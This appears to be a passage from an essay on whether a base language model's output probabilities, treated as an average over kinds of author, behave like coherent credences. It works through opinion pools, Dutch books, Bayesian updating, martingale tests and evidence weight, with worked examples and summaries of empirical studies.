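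One non-arbitrary choice is to weight each wording by how often people use it, and a base model can supply these frequencies itself. The weighted average is then the share of "yes" among all the texts that raise the question. But this share would change if more writers started opening with "Did you know", even if nobody learned anything about the Wall.

Experimenters can also average a model's answers to a question and its opposite. In the earlier example, a model gave "yes" a probability of 0.11 when asked whether the Earth is flat and 0.95 when asked whether it is round. Counting a "yes" to "round" as a "no" to "flat" gives an average of $(0.11 + 0.05)/2 = 0.08$ for a flat Earth. The corresponding figure for a round Earth is 0.92. With this formula, the two figures always add up to 1, whatever probabilities the model gives.

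The averaging doesn't fully remove the habit that caused the mismatch either. Suppose that a share $k$ of people agree with whatever the question suggests, and that the others answer consistently, with a share $s$ of them believing in a flat Earth. Then

$$k + (1-k)s = 0.11, \qquad k + (1-k)(1-s) = 0.95$$

Adding the equations gives $1 + k = 1.06$, so 6% of people agree with either statement, and about 5.3% of the rest believe in a flat Earth. The averaged figure of 0.08 is higher because averaging treats that 6% as evenly divided on the shape of the Earth.

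### A pool of opinions

Statisticians call a weighted mean of several people's probabilities a linear opinion pool. The author mixture is one, with kinds of author as its members. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat the authors behind a training corpus as agents and compare two ways of combining them. With weights $\beta_i$ that add up to 1, the linear and logarithmic pools are

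$$P_{\text{lin}}(o) = \sum_i \beta_i P_i(o), \qquad P_{\text{log}}(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

where $o$ is an outcome, $P_i(o)$ is the probability that member $i$ gives it, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

For the three kinds of author in the original Great Wall example, the linear pool is 0.31 and the logarithmic pool is 0.14. They differ because the logarithmic pool multiplies probabilities, which gives more influence to members who are nearly certain. Log loss drives a model's output toward the linear pool. Inside the network, adding scores before the softmax produces a logarithmic pool, so a model may combine its internal components logarithmically to reproduce a linear pool of authors.

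Lee and colleagues compare linear pooling to a random dictatorship, in which a lottery picks one member to decide alone. This is a good description of how an ideal base model writes. The 0.31 is the chance that the lottery picks someone who says yes, and the members don't arrive at it by discussion.

They also prove that a linear pool cannot benefit one member without harming another, if each member's benefit is the average log probability it gives to what the pool produces. Their proof assumes that members favour the outcomes they predict. This assumption fits authors only loosely, since people can expect others to repeat a myth without wanting them to. But the result illustrates how little a linear pool resembles a compromise reached by its members.

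A linear pool can also connect claims that every member considers unrelated. Suppose that half of the authors are careful and affirm any popular myth 2% of the time, while the other half are credulous and affirm it 90% of the time. Each author's answer on one myth is independent of their answer on another. The pool gives a probability of 0.46 that an author will say the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and the same probability that they will say people use only a tenth of their brains. Once the author has affirmed the first claim, the probability that they will affirm the second rises to 0.88. This is the right prediction about the author, but it would be absurd as a credence, because the visibility of the Wall is no evidence about brains.

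### Coherence about text and about claims

A pool's opinions do fit together in one important respect. When the mixture reads a context $c$, dividing the probability of $c$ followed by $x$ by the probability of $c$ gives

$$p(x \mid c) = \frac{\sum_a p(a)\,p(c \mid a)\,p(x \mid a, c)}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\,p(c \mid a')} = \sum_a p(a \mid c)\, p(x \mid a, c)$$

which is the earlier formula for reweighting authors. Conditioning the pool is therefore the same as letting each member update on $c$ and then pooling the results with the new weights. With the old weights, the two procedures would generally give different answers.

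The ideal mixture is thus a probability distribution over strings and obeys the rules of probability. A standard way to test whether someone's probabilities obey these rules is to look for a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the person but together guarantee a loss. *From Prompts to Posteriors* gives the example of an agent that assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. If the agent buys a ticket on each outcome that pays $1 if it happens, at prices it considers fair, it spends $1.10 and collects $1. No set of bets on what a text will contain is a Dutch book against the ideal mixture.

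Bets on the Great Wall, however, can be inconsistent even if each possible writer is perfectly consistent about it. Suppose some of the writers are careful and the rest repeat popular facts. The question "Is it a myth that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon?" appears mostly on pages by careful writers, so the average gives them more weight for that question than for "Is the Great Wall visible from the Moon?"

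| Kind of author | Share, plain question | Says "yes" (visible) | Share, "myth" question | Says "yes" (a myth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful writers | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Repeaters | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Average | – | 0.28 | – | 0.94 |

Each author's two figures add up to 1, but the averages add up to 1.22. Someone who treated the averages as credences would pay $1.22 for two tickets that together return exactly $1. Both averages are correct as predictions of text, because they concern two different pages, and the answer can easily be "yes" on both.

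An author who answers both questions on the same page and sticks to one view never answers "yes" to both, and a good predictor would expect this. Its answers should therefore fit together better within a text than across texts. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tests both cases by asking models for the probabilities of related future events, either in separate chats or all in one. For example, a new Spider-Man film cannot be likelier to score at least 95% on Rotten Tomatoes than to score at least 90%. The paper treats coherence within one chat as the weaker requirement. A model that met it might still have no settled opinion, since it could see its earlier answers and adjust the later ones to fit.

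*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models on the law of total probability. Under this law, the probability of a delay should equal its probability if it snows times the chance of snow, plus its probability if it doesn't snow times the chance of no snow. The least coherent model was about 4.5 times worse than the most coherent. Persistent incoherence was specific to particular items and was a sign that the model's answer was wrong, so developers who reduce it are likely to make a model more accurate about the world. The author average would still be somewhat incoherent about claims even if the model predicted text perfectly.

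### Responding to evidence

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested base models from five families, with up to 14 billion parameters. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." By Bayes' rule, if someone who prefers Austen is eight times as likely to say this as someone who prefers Shakespeare, the odds on Austen should rise eightfold. The researchers calculated this ratio from the probability the model gave the sentence after each name. They then measured how much the model's odds on Austen changed when the sentence came before the name.

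Over 6,460 such comparisons per model, the correlation between the expected and actual changes, both on a logarithmic scale, was between 0.48 and 0.74 for the tabulated models, and it rose with model size. The actual changes were too small in every model. Bayes' rule requires the slope of the actual change on the expected one to be 1, but it was 0.30 to 0.48, so evidence that should multiply the odds by 8 typically multiplied them by only about 1.8 to 2.7. Imran and colleagues do not know why, and they caution that these probabilities may not measure a model's credences.

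Their test checks whether the model treats two sentences as reports of facts whose order doesn't matter, as someone with beliefs about the speaker presumably would. This requires more than coherence over strings. "My favourite author is Jane Austen. I prefer reading social observers" and the same sentences in reverse order are different strings, so no rule of probability requires them to be equally likely, and people may well give a name first and a reason afterwards much more often than the reverse. The base models treated the sentences this way to a considerable degree, though imperfectly.

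Instruction-trained models can also err in the opposite direction. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed seven of them, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, up to 100 flips of a biased coin and asked them to predict the next one. The smaller models often kept their probabilities too close to one half, while the larger ones often pushed them too far towards 0 or 1. Some smaller models' predictions also differed visibly depending on whether the same flips arrived one at a time or all in one prompt.

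### Forecasts that drift

If a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Friday at 60% today but expects to put it at 70% tomorrow, she should say 70% now. New information may move her forecast either way, but she shouldn't be able to predict the direction. Probability theorists call a quantity with this property a martingale.

A coin of unknown bias gives a simple case. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the probability of heads after $k$ heads in $n$ tosses is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. After three heads in four tosses it is 4/6, or 0.667. Another head would raise it to 5/7 and a tail would lower it to 4/7, so the expected next forecast is

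$$\tfrac{4}{6} \times \tfrac{5}{7} + \tfrac{2}{6} \times \tfrac{4}{7} = \tfrac{4}{6}$$

which is the present forecast.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned this into a test of language models. After a model has seen $n$ outcomes, it should give the next outcome the same distribution as any later one:

$$P(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) = P(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n})$$

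The right-hand side averages over everything the model might generate in between. They illustrate this with a drug trial in which a company has results for 50 patients and uses a model to fill in the other 50. If the equation fails, the forecast for a patient can depend on whether the company fills in that patient first or last, because conditioning on the model's own guesses shifts its average forecast.

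In their main experiment, Falck and colleagues gave each model 50 coin flips and had it generate more. Over 25 further flips, most of the models, including GPT-3, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, generally stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian forecaster. Deviations were more frequent over 100 further flips. When the data were numbers from a bell curve instead, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated within 50 further numbers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coin flips than the largest GPT-3 model. Falck and colleagues think this may be because the newer models had received instruction training.

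They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. For base models, this is a rather harsh summary of the coin results because, as they point out, small lapses accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of a lapse at each flip, it has a 22% chance of at least one within 25 flips and a 63% chance within 100.

A perfect text predictor could also fail this test. People who make up coin flips tend to avoid long runs. Suppose they switch sides 60% of the time. After a head, the probability of tails is then 0.60 for the next flip but 0.48 for the one after it, so the equation fails even though both figures correctly describe what the writers do. A violation is therefore evidence against reading the probability as an opinion about a coin, but it doesn't show that the text predictions are incoherent.

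In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer the same question many times, with the earlier answers in view. The probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when the sequence started with a few answers that the model had given independently. Kim and colleagues suggest that such a model has a coherent belief but fails to express it at once.

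Their accuracy figures make this doubtful. On a test of common-sense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked once, but its answers from long runs without the independent starting answers were right only 50% of the time. If the settled distribution was the model's real belief, its first answers were considerably more accurate than its beliefs.

Copying could also explain why the probabilities settle. Suppose an urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and each ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls is a martingale that settles at a value that depends only on luck in the early draws. The chance of drawing red next follows the same formula as an ideal observer's probability that a coin will next land heads. A model that tended to repeat its earlier answers could behave similarly without having an opinion on the question. Kim and colleagues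 accept that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but not sufficient.

### The evidence behind a number

Two forecasters who agree on a probability can still differ in how firmly they hold it. Under the formula above, one head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give heads a probability of 0.5. Another head raises it to 0.60 in the first case but only to 0.51 in the second. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the current prediction the content of a belief. They use "weight" for the number of new observations that the prediction is worth.

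To measure the weight, they gave models evidence about a coin, added $m$ new tosses, and estimated how much the final answer depended on the old proportion of heads, $a$, and on the new one, $S$. The weight is

$$w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

If a model has read 64 tosses and then reads 16 more, the old evidence should count four times as much as the new, so $w$ should be $16 \times 4 = 64$. It should be the same whether the model read the 64 tosses as a list of heads and tails or as a summary such as "48 heads and 16 tails", because for a coin both contain the same evidence.

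For the nine chat models the experimenters tested, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, it mattered a great deal whether the models were given the full list or the summary. The 64 observations counted as 20 to 53 with the full list and as 9 to 151 with the summary. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. The result also depended on the question. For the 397-billion-parameter model, the summary counted as 9 observations when the experimenters asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, but as 25 when they asked for the probability of heads on the next toss.

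For a more direct comparison, Li and colleagues took lists and summaries that had led a model to almost the same estimate and added the same sixteen tosses to each. The estimate moved equally far after a list and after a summary in only one of the six models tested. In four models it moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a list, and in the other it moved 2.5 times as far after a list as after a summary.

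Li and colleagues propose that the models work out the weight of their evidence from the text each time, rather than keeping a running count. This fits their finding that the problem nearly disappeared when three of the models reasoned before answering. Those models wrote out the old and new counts, added them, and then gave the 64 observations a weight of 58 to 67 in either form. Two leading commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, also gave both forms a weight close to 64, but they may have done some computation before the visible reply.

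None of these are base models, so the results don't measure the author average directly. But the average is read from a single next-token probability, without any written reasoning. If base models behave similarly, the same news could change two identical probabilities quite differently, and an observer would need to know how a credence changes with news as well as its current value.

Even an ideal author mixture has no single weight. In the original Great Wall example, one "yes" raised the probability that the same writer would say yes again from 0.31 to 0.77. A forecaster would change their estimate this much if their 0.31 were worth half an observation. If an unrelated writer gives the next answer, a model that has learned the rate from thousands of pages should barely change its prediction. The 0.31 therefore has very little weight as a prediction about this writer but a great deal as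 a prediction about writers in general. Neither weight measures how much evidence about the Wall supports the number.

### The comparison with people

A defender of the credence view can reply that people would fail many of these tests too. In a blog post on the psychology of language models, Wilder accepts that nobody fully meets the standards of rationality, and argues that it is useful to attribute beliefs to a system if its behaviour is coherent enough. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) argues that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that are not fully consistent as probabilities.

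Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models break the rules of probability in systematic ways that resemble human errors. When they asked a model to judge the same event repeatedly, its answers varied most for events of intermediate probability, as people's do. People also misjudge the weight of evidence. The psychologists Griffin and Tversky, cited by Li and colleagues, found that people's confidence depends more on how strongly the evidence points one way than on how much of it there is.

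The reply succeeds against anyone who argues that incoherent numbers cannot be credences. Hofweber and colleagues already allowed for incoherent credences, and having beliefs can't require passing a test that no human passes. It is less clear how the models' inconsistencies compare in size with people's. Purushothama and colleagues compared their models with people's answers to only one form of the insurance question, so their study doesn't show how much people's answers would have shifted across all nine wordings.

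The reply is weaker as a defense of the author average, because the two kinds of inconsistency have different sources. Zhu and Griffiths draw on the Bayesian Sampler theory, in which people judge a probability by bringing a few cases to mind and adjusting the result, so their answers are noisy readings of something more coherent. Smolin and Wilder similarly treat each of a model's outputs as a noisy sign of one underlying belief. For their instruction-trained models, adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions. If a base model had an underlying belief of this kind, that belief would be a better candidate for its credence than the average, which would at most be evidence of it.

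Wilder also asks whether a model that adopts very different personas is a platform that simulates several agents or a single agent with beliefs beneath the personas. Inconsistent answers would be a fault in a single agent, but from a platform they may only show that the simulated agents disagree. The author average fits the platform description better.

If a person learns that her probabilities that the Wall is visible and that its visibility is a myth add up to 1.22, she has a reason to change at least one of them. The same total is no reason to change the predictions of an ideal author mixture, because 0.28 and 0.94 both accurately predict what people write after two different questions. More training on the same text would keep the total at 1.22.
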